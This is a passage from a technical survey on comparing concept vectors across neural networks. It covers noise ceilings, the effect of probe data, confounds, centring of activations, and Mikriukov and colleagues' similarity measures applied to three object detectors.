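With 50 photos in each group, the AUROC is already close to its maximum, but two researchers who used separate photos would get vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.40. Each vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.63 with the true direction, which keeps the groups' average scores about 2.5 standard deviations apart, enough to classify most photos correctly. The rest of each vector is mostly noise, which differs between the two.

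The EfficientNet vectors in the earlier table show the same pattern, with an F1 score of 0.979 and a cosine of 0.638 between runs. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a vector is stable enough to compare with another. If two networks both have highly accurate classifiers for "striped" but their vectors disagree, noise alone could be the reason.

### The ceiling on agreement between networks

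Even after a researcher has mapped one network's feature space onto the other's, noise limits how high the cosine between their vectors can be. Let the estimates be d_A + e_A and d_B + e_B, with split-half agreements r_A and r_B. If the errors are again nearly perpendicular to everything else, the dot product of the estimates is about d_A·d_B, while the noise makes both estimates longer. Dividing by their lengths gives

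$$\cos(v_A, v_B) \approx \cos(d_A, d_B)\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}.$$

Even if the two true directions are identical, and so have a cosine of 1, the measured cosine can reach only about √(r_A r_B), the *noise ceiling*.

Suppose the split-half agreement for "striped" is 0.81 in network A and 0.64 in network B. The ceiling is √(0.81·0.64) = 0.72. A measured cosine of 0.66 then understates the agreement, because it implies that the true directions have a cosine of about 0.66/0.72 = 0.92.

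This calculation assumes that each compared vector was computed from half of the probe data, like the vectors used to calculate r_A and r_B. Vectors computed from all the data contain less noise. For these, setting m = 2 in the earlier formula raises the agreements to 0.90 and 0.78, and the ceiling to 0.84. A measured cosine of 0.66 would then imply a true cosine of about 0.79. Without this adjustment, the networks would seem more similar than they are.

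The formula also assumes that the errors in the two networks are independent, which is often false because researchers usually show both networks the same photos. If the striped photos are brighter than the others, both vectors may tilt towards brightness, and the measured cosine can exceed the ceiling. A simple remedy is to compute network A's vector from one half of the photos and network B's from the other, then swap the halves and average the two cosines. The cosines that Mikriukov and colleagues report are not suitable as r_A or r_B because their runs shared most of their training images, which would probably make the ceiling too high.

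The errors must also be spread over many dimensions. If they are spread evenly over 600 directions, the cosine between two independent errors is typically about 0.04 in size, which is small enough to ignore. With ten directions it is about 0.3, so a single random split can give a misleading value of r. Averaging over many splits reduces this problem but does not remove it, because all the splits use the same photos.

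Finally, the formula requires the errors to average out to zero. They do for the difference of means, but a classifier's direction can shift systematically as the sample grows, so the formula is only approximate for classifiers.

Split-half agreement cannot detect a bias that both halves share. If every striped photo shows a zebra, each half may give a vector that mixes stripes with manes and grass, and the cosine between the two vectors can be close to 1. Finding this error requires photos from another source.

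## How the choice of probe data changes the vector

Photos from another source can change a concept vector far more than a new sample from the same source. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this within a single network in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), so differences between networks did not affect their results.

### One network, two photo collections

Ramaswamy and colleagues used a ResNet18 that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene. They took probe data from two labelled collections, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), and used 60 percent of each to train the concept vectors. For each of 32 concepts, they computed one vector per collection in the network's second-to-last layer, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The table shows some of the results. Each AUROC was measured on new images from the same collection.

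| Concept | AUROC, ADE20k | AUROC, Pascal | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Person | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
| Chair | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.034 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for each concept were nearly perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the average cosine as 0.078 in one place and 0.087 in another, probably because the 32 values have a median of 0.078 and a mean of 0.0875. Two random directions in this layer's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, so the two vectors for a concept have a little in common.

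Some of the disagreement must be sampling noise, but the paper has no baseline, such as split-half agreement within ADE20k, to show how much. We can make a rough estimate for "chair", which appears in 16.7 percent of ADE20k images and 13.5 percent of Pascal images, or about 1,980 and 820 training photos. If the units varied independently and equally, the noise ceiling would be about 0.86, far above the measured 0.034. The real ceiling is probably lower because units correlate with each other, and logistic regression then estimates the weights poorly along directions in which activations hardly vary. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tuned the strength of the penalty on validation data, and different penalties can produce different directions. Still, noise alone could explain the result only if it were much worse than this estimate.

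Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom photos tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's tend to show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues also labelled individual units with the concept that best matched their responses. A unit is a fixed direction that doesn't have to be estimated, but about half of the 123 units they examined got very different labels from the two collections. One unit was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

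They recommend probe data that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's final layer on each collection to imitate the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched the original's predictions for 75.7 percent of images with ADE20k and 63.7 percent with Pascal. This advice is hard to follow when comparing networks trained on different photos, because there may be no single collection that resembles both training sets. Running the same test on both networks would at least show whether a collection suits one better than the other.

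Language models have a similar problem. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a linear classifier for truthfulness on each of several tasks and found that the classifiers generally failed on the other tasks. They transferred better between some pairs of tasks. When each classifier was restricted to a few units, the two classifiers for such a pair tended to have more units in common.

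### Entangled concepts

A vector labelled "red" may also represent other properties. Nicolson and colleagues call the vector v for one concept *entangled* with a second concept if

$$v \cdot a^{+} > v \cdot a^{-}$$

for every activation a⁺ with the second concept and every activation a⁻ without it. For example, a "red" vector is entangled with "triangle" if it gives every image of triangles a higher score than every image without them.

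To study this, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each image contains four shapes of various colours and textures. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so a network has to represent the individual properties to classify the images accurately. They trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. The cosine between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first network and slightly positive in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as the cosine between two vectors for the same concept.

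The entanglement also distorted TCAV scores. In the second network, "red" had a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably was not using colour.

The probe data changed along with the networks, so the results don't necessarily show that the three networks represent "red" differently. Nicolson and colleagues generated the probe images with the same combinations that occurred in each training set, so in the second and third versions every example of "red" was a red triangle. Even a network with completely separate directions for colour and shape would produce a mixed vector from such images. Using the first version's probe images in all three networks would show how much of the entanglement comes from the networks, although two of them were trained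 without red squares.

Natural photos can mix concepts in the same way. In a ResNet50, the vector for "sidewalk" was unusually similar to the one for "hedge", and many of the hedge photos showed a hedge beside a path or road.

### Position and layer

Nicolson and colleagues call a vector *spatially dependent* if it scores every image with the concept in one place above every image with the concept in another, as their vectors for stripes on only one side of the image do. To see which positions a vector depends on, they computed the norm of its weights across all channels at each position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the "stripes on the left" vector had a high TCAV score, while the "stripes on the right" vector often scored no differently from random vectors.

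With evenly distributed probe images, individual vectors for "striped" still gave some positions more weight than others, and the pattern changed with the random photos used as negatives. It disappeared only in the average over 30 vectors. If a researcher compares two networks using one such vector from each, part of the difference may come from these chance variations in position weights. Averaging the activations over positions before computing the vectors avoids this.

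The choice of layer can also affect a comparison. Let f be the function that turns an earlier layer's activation into a later layer's. Vectors v₁ and v₂ for the same concept are *consistent* across the two layers if

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every input's activation a. A ReLU is usually enough to prevent this. Suppose v₁ adds 2 to a unit just before the ReLU. If the unit is at 1, its output rises from 1 to 3, but if it is at −3, its output stays at 0. No single v₂ can match both changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistency requires f to be a linear function plus a function that repeats with period v₁, which is unlikely in a real network. In ResNet50, "striped" vectors from different layers came closer to consistency than random vectors did. But even when they optimised v₂ to be as consistent as possible, some error remained.

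Different layers can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. In the Elements network, "cross" appeared from its TCAV scores to have a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers detected the shapes with over 93 percent accuracy in both. The layers rarely split evenly on the direction of a concept's influence, doing so in 5.5 percent of cases for Elements and 2.1 percent for ResNet50. Still, comparing a middle layer of one network with a late layer of another could make a difference in depth look like a difference between the networks, which is another reason to compute vectors in several layers.

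### What the negative examples contribute

A concept vector represents the difference between two groups of examples, so changing the negative examples can change its meaning. Nicolson and colleagues found this in a ResNet50 they trained to detect melanoma in photos of skin lesions. The concepts included "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", and the dataset also marked lesions without such structures.

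The classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65 percent accurate with random photos as negatives. Using photos in which the concept was absent raised this to 60 to 75 percent, but the vectors no longer seemed to represent the labelled concepts. Vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar. "Regular vascular structures" had a positive cosine similarity only with "irregular vascular structures", at 0.11. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect it arose because the opposite concepts had the same negatives.

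Suppose, for example, that one unit responds to visible blood vessels and another to how regular they are. The mean activation is (2, 1) for regular vessels, (2, −1) for irregular ones and (0, 0) when vessels are absent. If the examples without vessels serve as negatives, the differences of means are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine is 0.6 because both mostly represent the presence of vessels. If the regular and irregular groups instead serve as each other's negatives, with the same network and positive examples, the vectors are (0, 2) and (0, −2), and their cosine is −1.

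Shared negatives can make unrelated concepts look similar. If the mean activations of two concepts and their shared negatives are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two concept vectors meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Plausible results do not rule out such problems. The TCAV scores in the melanoma network mostly agreed across layers, and irregular features raised the melanoma output, as a doctor would expect. The scores were also similar with both kinds of negatives. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores, because one was too inaccurate and the other did not seem to represent the intended concepts.

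### Accurate vectors for the wrong concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained vectors on false positives, without any examples of the concept. These vectors had an average cosine of 0.62 with the ordinary vectors for the same concepts, compared with 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". This is further evidence that ordinary vectors include features that merely accompany the concept. However, 0.62 may overstate the share of those features, because both sets of vectors were trained with the same negatives and some false positives may resemble the concept itself, as a truck resembles a car.

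A more direct test replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that did not contain the concept. If a "horse" vector mainly detects pasture, it should fail on a horse against a different background. The table compares vectors trained on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. The mask-trained vectors learned to match the object's outline, much like Net2Vec. The last column gives the share of the evidence for the concept that came from inside that outline.

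| Vector | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D, classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| 3D, difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| 3D, mask-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| 1D, classifier | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| 1D, difference of means | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| 1D, mask-trained | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |
| 1D, average of classifier and mask-trained | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 |

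With random backgrounds, none of the vectors did much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Part of the drop may come from the network, which was not trained on objects with mismatched backgrounds. The mask-trained vectors did best on this test, but they were less accurate on ordinary photos and tended to respond more to textures, such as shiny metal for "car". Averaging the classifier and mask-trained vectors kept the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photos and slightly improved the result with random backgrounds.

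Larger training sets made the classifier and mask-trained vectors more accurate, but not the difference of means. If 99 of 100 car photos include a road, the one exception hardly affects the mean, whereas a classifier can move its boundary to accommodate it. The difference of means therefore depends more on probe data that don't mix the concept with something else.

### The same photos in two networks

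If two networks use the same probe data, differences between their vectors can't come from using different photos. But a *confound*, a property that accompanies the concept in the probe data, can still affect the networks differently.

Suppose every boat in the probe data is on a lake, and every photo without a boat shows a city street. Network A has one unit, which responds to hulls. Networks B and C each have one unit, which responds to water. The table shows the scores on each network's "boat" vector for the two kinds of probe photo and two new kinds of photo.

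| Photo | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake (probe data) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| City street (probe data) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat on a trailer (new) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty lake (new) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

On the probe photos, all three networks have an AUROC of 1 and their scores agree perfectly. When the new photos are included, the correlation between A and B falls to 0, which shows that their vectors represent different things. The correlation between B and C is still 1 because both detect water. Even on a balanced set of photos, comparing the networks' scores is therefore not enough to show that neither B nor C detects boats. This requires the labels, which give an AUROC for "boat" of 1 in A but 0.5 in B and C over all four kinds of photo.

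Recomputing the vectors from all four kinds of photo can show whether the network or the probe data caused the problem. In networks B and C, the difference of means becomes zero because each network's only unit does not distinguish boats from anything else. A network with one unit for hulls and another for water would get the vector (4, 4) from the original probe data but (4, 0) from all four kinds of photo. This network does represent boats, so the original probe data caused the confounding.

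Something similar may happen with truth in language models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on true and false affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on the statements' negations. The classifiers failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in the more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance level.

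One possible confound is whether the words in a statement belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair a city with the right country, but only the first is true. A vector that detected matching pairs would therefore rank affirmative statements correctly and negated ones backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this kind of reversal in classifiers trained on simple affirmative facts. From layer 4 onward, they were almost perfect on such facts, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, so the difference between the Llama models could partly reflect the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues chose the layer that best separated true from false statements, but in Llama-2-7B only one topic had a clear peak.

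Image classifiers can also differ in whether they have a direction for the confound. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) studied classifiers trained on coloured digits. Factorising the activations produced a direction for colour in the classifiers that had learned to use it as a shortcut, but not in the unbiased ones. If colour also correlated with the digit in the probe data, the concept vector could represent colour in a biased classifier and shape in an unbiased one.

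### Checks for confounds

The most informative check is a test set that separates the concept from its likely confounds, such as photos of boats without water and water without boats. If such photos are hard to find, researchers can replace backgrounds or generate synthetic images. They still have to identify the confound first, and maps of where in an image the vector responds can help by highlighting, for example, the water around a boat or the road under a car.

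Another check is to predict the concept without using the network at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the accuracy of a prediction from simple properties of the input the *floor*, and the best accuracy possible from the full input the *ceiling*. Accuracy here is R², the share of the variation in the labels that a prediction explains. The score for a network's activations then becomes

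$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{network}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

With a ceiling of 0.9, a network score of 0.6 gives U = 0.67 if the floor is 0, but 0.25 if the floor is 0.5. Garg applied the floor to four influential studies of what language models represent, and found that the text alone largely explained some of their results. Two networks tested on the same probe data have the same floor and ceiling, so this correction can't change which one scores higher, but it shows how much of a high score in both could come from a simple cue.

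A copy of the network with random weights gives a similar baseline. Classifiers that Bao and colleagues trained on a randomised Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The direction therefore came from training, but it may represent a learned association between words rather than truth.

These checks also require probe images that nobody has tampered with. Someone who can edit the images may be able to change the resulting vector without visibly changing the pictures, so the source of a shared collection matters.

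Researchers can repeat the comparison with a second photo collection, which gives each network two vectors for the concept. Suppose they then use all four vectors to score the same new photos. If the scores from network A's two vectors correlate at 0.5, while the scores from A and B correlate at 0.6 when both vectors come from the same collection, then changing the photos had a larger effect than changing the network.

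## Comparing how concept vectors respond to the same images

Two networks can give the same photos the same concept scores even if their concept vectors point in unrelated directions. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, give a short proof for networks that differ only by a rotation. Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the two networks' activations for an input x, and a₁ and a₂ their vectors for one concept. Suppose a rotation U turns the second network's activations and vector into the first's, so that f₁(x) = Uf₂(x) and a₁ = Ua₂. Since UᵀU = I,

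$$a_1 \cdot f_1(x) = (Ua_2)^{\top}Uf_2(x) = a_2^{\top}U^{\top}Uf_2(x) = a_2 \cdot f_2(x).$$

Every photo gets the same score in both networks, even though the cosine between their concept vectors, a₁ and a₂, may be close to zero. A researcher who wants to know whether two networks represent "striped" similarly should therefore compare the scores rather than the vectors.

The proof omits the constant that a classifier adds to its scores, but a constant does not affect a correlation. The assumption that the vectors rotate along with the activations holds for the difference of means and for linear SVMs. It can fail for a classifier trained with Adam if training stops before reaching the best solution, because Adam treats each coordinate separately. Konz and colleagues trained their classifiers with Adam.

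They used the argument to explain why they compared classifiers by accuracy instead of cosine. They trained 20 copies of ResNet18 from different random starts on a tenth of ImageNet and tested for two concepts, "snake" and a sharp transition from fine detail to a smooth area. Accuracy at a given layer was similar across copies, and it stayed the same when they retrained the networks without the 10,000 images that had contributed most to the concept. But the proof allows a stronger test than accuracy, because two equally accurate classifiers can be wrong about different photos. The second concept also had only 20 test images, so its accuracy could change only in steps of five percentage points.

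### Networks that differ by more than a rotation

Two networks can behave identically even if their feature spaces are not rotated copies of each other. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two networks give identical output scores for every input, and their last hidden layers have the same width and no redundant dimensions, then some invertible matrix A and shift b map the first network's last hidden activations x to the second's, x′ = Ax + b. This map can stretch or skew the feature space as well as rotate it. Every linear probe with weights w in the first network then has a counterpart in the second, with weights A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w), that gives each input the same score.

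Computing a concept vector separately in each network does not always produce this counterpart. The difference of means v becomes Av, and the score becomes

$$(Av)\cdot(Ax + b) = v^{\top}A^{\top}A\,x + \text{constant}.$$

For rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, AᵀA is a multiple of the identity, so the new scores correlate perfectly with the old ones. A stretch along one axis generally lowers the correlation. Logistic regression without a penalty does produce the weights A⁻ᵀw, so its scores would correlate perfectly for any A and b. This holds only if the regression has a single best solution, which it lacks when it can separate the training photos perfectly. In that case, training approaches a direction that depends on distances between activations, which A changes. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer. Lee and Kondor expect that earlier layers may follow different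 or only approximate rules.

A stricter test is to train a classifier on one model's activations and apply it unchanged to the other's. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses this test, called cross-model linear probes, to compare models that turn texts into vectors. The test requires the two models to share coordinates, so low accuracy could just mean that one feature space is a rotated copy of the other. It is therefore better suited to comparing two versions of one model than models from separate training runs.

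### Correlating concept scores

Mikriukov and colleagues built two measures of similarity on the idea of comparing responses in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*. The first is *supervised*, meaning that someone has to supply examples of the concepts. The researcher chooses a layer in each network, A and B, and computes vectors for the same M concepts in both from the same probe images. The next step is to run N test images through both networks, average each activation over its positions, and score each image by the cosine between its activation and the concept vector. If c_A^i is the vector for concept i in layer A and x_{A,k} is the activation for image k, the score is

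$$s^{i}_{A,k} = \cos\!\left(c^{i}_{A},\, x_{A,k}\right).$$

Each concept now has one list of N scores per network. The *supervised feature space similarity* is the Pearson correlation between the two lists, averaged over the concepts:

$$\text{SFSS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\operatorname{corr}\!\left(\left(s^{i}_{A,k}\right)_{k=1}^{N},\; \left(s^{i}_{B,k}\right)_{k=1}^{N}\right).$$

The layers can differ in width because the formula compares scores, not coordinates. But the final average hides differences between concepts. Correlations of 0.9 for "head", 0.9 for "torso" and 0 for "legs" give the same average, 0.6, as three correlations of 0.6. An engineer who needs a detector that represents legs well would need the separate correlations.

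### Why the activations should be centred first

A small example shows which differences between networks this measure ignores. Suppose network A has two units, its concept vector is (1, 0), and three test photos give the activations (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Each of the other columns in the table shows network A with one change. The cells for each photo give the activation, then its cosine with the concept vector.

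| | Network A | Rotated by 90 degrees | Second unit tripled | Shifted by (−3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Photo 1 | (1, 0): 1 | (0, 1): 1 | (1, 0): 1 | (−2, 0): −1 |
| Photo 2 | (1, 1): 0.71 | (−1, 1): 0.71 | (1, 3): 0.32 | (−2, 1): −0.89 |
| Photo 3 | (0, 1): 0 | (−1, 0): 0 | (0, 3): 0 | (−3, 1): −0.95 |
| Correlation with network A | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.27 |

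The rotation makes the two concept vectors perpendicular but leaves all the scores unchanged, consistent with the proof. Tripling the second unit lowers the correlation to 0.90, because photo 2's activation is now longer and points further away from the concept vector. The shift changes the correlation from perfect to slightly negative.

None of these changes has to affect the network's behaviour. The next layer can rotate its weights, divide one of them by three, or absorb the shift into its own constants. The concept vector doesn't reveal the shift either. If it is a difference of means, the shift cancels,

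$$(\mu^{+} + b) - (\mu^{-} + b) = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-},$$

and a classifier with a free constant term can keep its direction too. Only the cosine changes, because it measures angles from the origin, and the activations have moved relative to the origin.

The effect of a shift is easiest to see when the activations lie close together compared with their distance from the origin. Let m be their mean, δ the difference between one activation and the mean, and v a concept vector of length 1. To a first approximation,

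$$\cos(v,\, m + \delta) \approx \text{constant} + \frac{1}{\lVert m \rVert}\Big(v - (v \cdot \hat m)\,\hat m\Big)\cdot \delta, \qquad \hat m = \frac{m}{\lVert m \rVert}.$$

The cosine therefore acts like a dot product with the part of v orthogonal to the mean. In the shifted network, the mean is (−2.33, 0.67), which points almost directly away from the concept vector v = (1, 0). The orthogonal part of v is about (0.08, 0.26), so the scores mainly follow the second unit, which is unrelated to the concept.

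Centring solves this problem. If the researcher subtracts each network's mean activation over the test images before computing the cosines, the shifted network's centred activations match network A's, and the correlation returns to 1. Both means must come from the same images. Using dot products instead of cosines also works, because a shift adds the same number to every dot product, which does not affect the Pearson correlation. However, a few images with unusually large activations can then largely determine the correlation.

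Mikriukov and colleagues' formula has no centring step. This could matter because a layer that ends in a ReLU has no negative activations, so its mean is above zero. We cannot tell whether centring would raise or lower their correlations without repeating the experiments.

### How the test images affect the correlation

The choice of test images determines which differences between vectors count. For dot-product scores within one network, the correlation between the scores of two vectors v and w is

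$$\operatorname{corr} = \frac{v^{\top}\Sigma\, w}{\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma\, v}\,\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test images' activations. This is a cosine in which each direction counts according to how much the images vary along it. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. But if the first unit has a variance of 9 over the test images, the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the scores correlate at (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8.

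Comparing scores is therefore less sensitive to noise than comparing vectors. Noise in any direction lowers the cosine between two estimates of a concept vector, but noise along directions in which the test images barely vary hardly affects the scores. Two estimates of "striped" with a cosine of 0.40 may therefore produce much more similar scores. To measure the remaining noise, a researcher can use split halves again, but correlate the two vectors' scores instead of taking their cosine. If scores from two networks correlate at 0.8, noise could account for most of the disagreement when the halves within each network correlate at 0.82, but not when they correlate at 0.99.

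The same weighting can also exaggerate agreement. If the test photos vary mostly in brightness, any two vectors that respond to brightness even slightly will have similar scores. Suppose brightness accounts for 81 percent of the variance of the scores in one network and 64 percent in the other, and both vectors score brighter photos higher. The correlation is then √(0.81·0.64) = 0.72, even if the remaining variation in the two sets of scores is uncorrelated.

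### Comparing masks of discovered concepts

The second measure of Mikriukov and colleagues is *unsupervised*. It uses ICE to find NCAVs separately in each layer, so nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, and then checks whether an NCAV in one network marks the same parts of the test images as an NCAV in the other. For each test image and NCAV, the method takes the map of the NCAV's strength at each position, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges the map to the size of the image. Pixels above a threshold form the mask. If M_i^k is the mask of the first network's i-th NCAV on image k, and M_j^k that of the second network's j-th, the *unsupervised concept similarity* is their average intersection over union:

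$$\text{UCS}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert M_i^{k} \cap M_j^{k} \rvert}{\lvert M_i^{k} \cup M_j^{k} \rvert}.$$

Computing this for every pair of NCAVs gives a table in which a match appears as a high value whose row and column are otherwise low. Images are a sensible common ground for this comparison. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* that concepts from two feature spaces have to be projected into a space that both networks share, such as the input or the output, before they can be compared.

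The choice of threshold can change the overlap from 1 to 0. Suppose an image has three equally large regions, and the concept's strength in them is (1, 0.6, 0.3) in one network and (0.3, 0.6, 1) in the other. With a threshold of 0.25, both masks cover all three regions, so the overlap is 1. With a threshold of 0.5, each mask covers two regions but they share only the middle one, so the overlap is 1/3. With a threshold of 0.75, the masks share no region, so the overlap is 0.

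If the method rescales each map separately, as its description suggests, the strongest point in every map becomes 1, so every image gets a mask for every concept, even when the concept is absent. In a photo without legs, each network's "legs" mask would mark whatever most resembled legs. Such photos would lower the average even if the networks agreed perfectly wherever legs were visible.

### Three object detectors

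Mikriukov and colleagues compared three object detectors with different *backbones*, the part of a detector that turns an image into activations that the rest of the detector uses. YOLOv5s has a DarkNet backbone, SSD has a VGG backbone, and their version of Faster R-CNN has MobileNetV3, a compact network designed for mobile devices. All three detectors were trained on MS COCO.

The test images came from two collections. CelebA contains 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, which are very similar in content. The other had 1,685 MS COCO photos with people in many positions and settings, each person taking up at least 20,000 pixels. Mikriukov and colleagues expected the variety of the images to affect the results.

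For the unsupervised measure, ICE extracted five NCAVs per layer from 100 CelebA photos and ten from 300 MS COCO photos. The overlaps were computed on another 100 photos from each collection, with a threshold of 0.25.

For the supervised measure, they trained 1D vectors on synthetic images made from patches that ICE had found in YOLOv5. Each image for "legs", "head" or "torso" had one to five patches, slightly enlarged or shrunk, on a background of random noise. Images for the face concepts ("hair", "upper face", "lower face" and "neck") had one patch each. They then computed the correlations for all seven concepts over 200 random MS COCO photos, in eleven layers of each detector.

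### Matching parts of the face

For CelebA, Mikriukov and colleagues found one layer in each detector where all five concepts had a counterpart in the other two. They could recognise every concept by looking at its masks. The table shows the overlap of the matching concepts for each pair of detectors. The last row shows the highest overlap between any two concepts that did not match.

| Concept | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 and SSD | SSD and Faster R-CNN |
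|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Upper face | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Lower face | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Neck | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Hair | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Highest overlap without a match | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The matches between YOLOv5 and SSD are the clearest, since even the weakest, for hair, is well above every overlap between different concepts. The matches between SSD and Faster R-CNN are less convincing. SSD's "lower face" overlaps almost equally with the lower face (0.389) and the upper face (0.385) in Faster R-CNN, and the lower face in Faster R-CNN overlaps slightly more with SSD's "neck" (0.408) than with its "lower face". The one-to-one match therefore depends partly on assigning all the concepts together.

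*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* makes this assignment explicit by reordering the columns of the table to maximise the sum of the diagonal. It treats a concept as changed if the overlap falls below a cut-off, and tests cut-offs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The study used the overlaps to see how manipulated images alter the concepts in an image classifier, not to compare classifiers, but the same cut-offs are useful for comparing the detectors here. All 15 matches in the table pass at 0.25, ten at 0.5 and only one at 0.75, so whether the detectors "share" a concept depends on the cut-off.

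Other layers matched less well. In one pair of layers from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, one YOLOv5 concept overlapped about equally with two Faster R-CNN concepts (0.47 and 0.48). In a pair from YOLOv5 and SSD, one SSD concept had no counterpart; its highest overlap was 0.06. Mikriukov and colleagues chose the layers in the table after inspecting masks and overlaps from many layers, so the table shows the best results rather than typical ones.

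Changing the threshold had a large effect on the matches between YOLOv5 and SSD:

| Concept | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Upper face | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Lower face | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Neck | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Hair | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

At a threshold of 0.25, "background" appears more similar across the two detectors than "hair", but at the higher thresholds "hair" appears more similar. Mikriukov and colleagues take the smaller drop in similarity for the two face concepts as a sign that these concepts are more robust. The difference could also reflect the shape of the maps. A background has no natural centre, so the strongest points in two networks may fall in different places even if both networks separate the person from the background equally well. The matches are more stable than the similarity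 scores, because each concept had the same best counterpart at all three thresholds.

Concepts from MS COCO were harder to match. Some of the ten NCAVs in each layer had no meaning that Mikriukov and colleagues could recognise, and some had no counterpart. They inspected the most similar pairs and found "legs", "head" and "background" in all three detectors. They conclude that varied photos make automatic discovery less reliable, and recommend collections of similar images. This helps with finding matches but limits what the matches can show, because five concepts that cover every part of a portrait are little evidence of how the detectors represent a street.

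### Similarity and depth

The supervised measure allowed Mikriukov and colleagues to compare many more layers. They first compared all 21 convolutional layers they had indexed in SSD with all 55 in YOLOv5. Similarity was highest between layers at about the same *relative depth*, such as a third of the way through each network. They conclude that a few evenly spaced layers are enough for an overall comparison of two networks.

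This agrees with the assumption behind the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, who compared copies of one network. However, the layers with the best face matches fit the pattern poorly. If we number the eleven layers that Mikriukov and colleagues selected in each detector from 0 to 10, the matching layer was number 3 in YOLOv5, between 5 and 6 in SSD, and number 9 in Faster R-CNN. For MS COCO the numbers were 4, 6 and 9. Part of the discrepancy may come from where the counting starts and stops, since the detectors divide processing between layers differently. Still, a researcher looking for the best match should search over layers rather than assume it lies at the same relative depth.

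Faster R-CNN's layers were similar to those of the other two detectors in two separate groups, layers 0 to 3 and layers 5 to 8. The comparison between YOLOv5 and SSD had no such pattern, so Mikriukov and colleagues attribute it to Faster R-CNN's backbone, MobileNetV3. They suggest that its *inverted residual blocks*, which widen and then narrow the activations and pass a copy of the narrow version forward, carry concept information through the network more effectively. They also found that similarity fell less in the deeper layers of Faster R-CNN. Their explanation based on these blocks is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by training the same detector with and without them. Each backbone also appeared in only one detector, so the pattern could come from another part of Faster R-CNN or from a single training run.

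Depth had a different effect in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), which also correlates concept responses over shared images. In four pairs of models, similarity was generally highest in the early layers and declined with depth. The two results are compatible, because layers at equal depth can match each other best even if that match weakens deeper in the networks.

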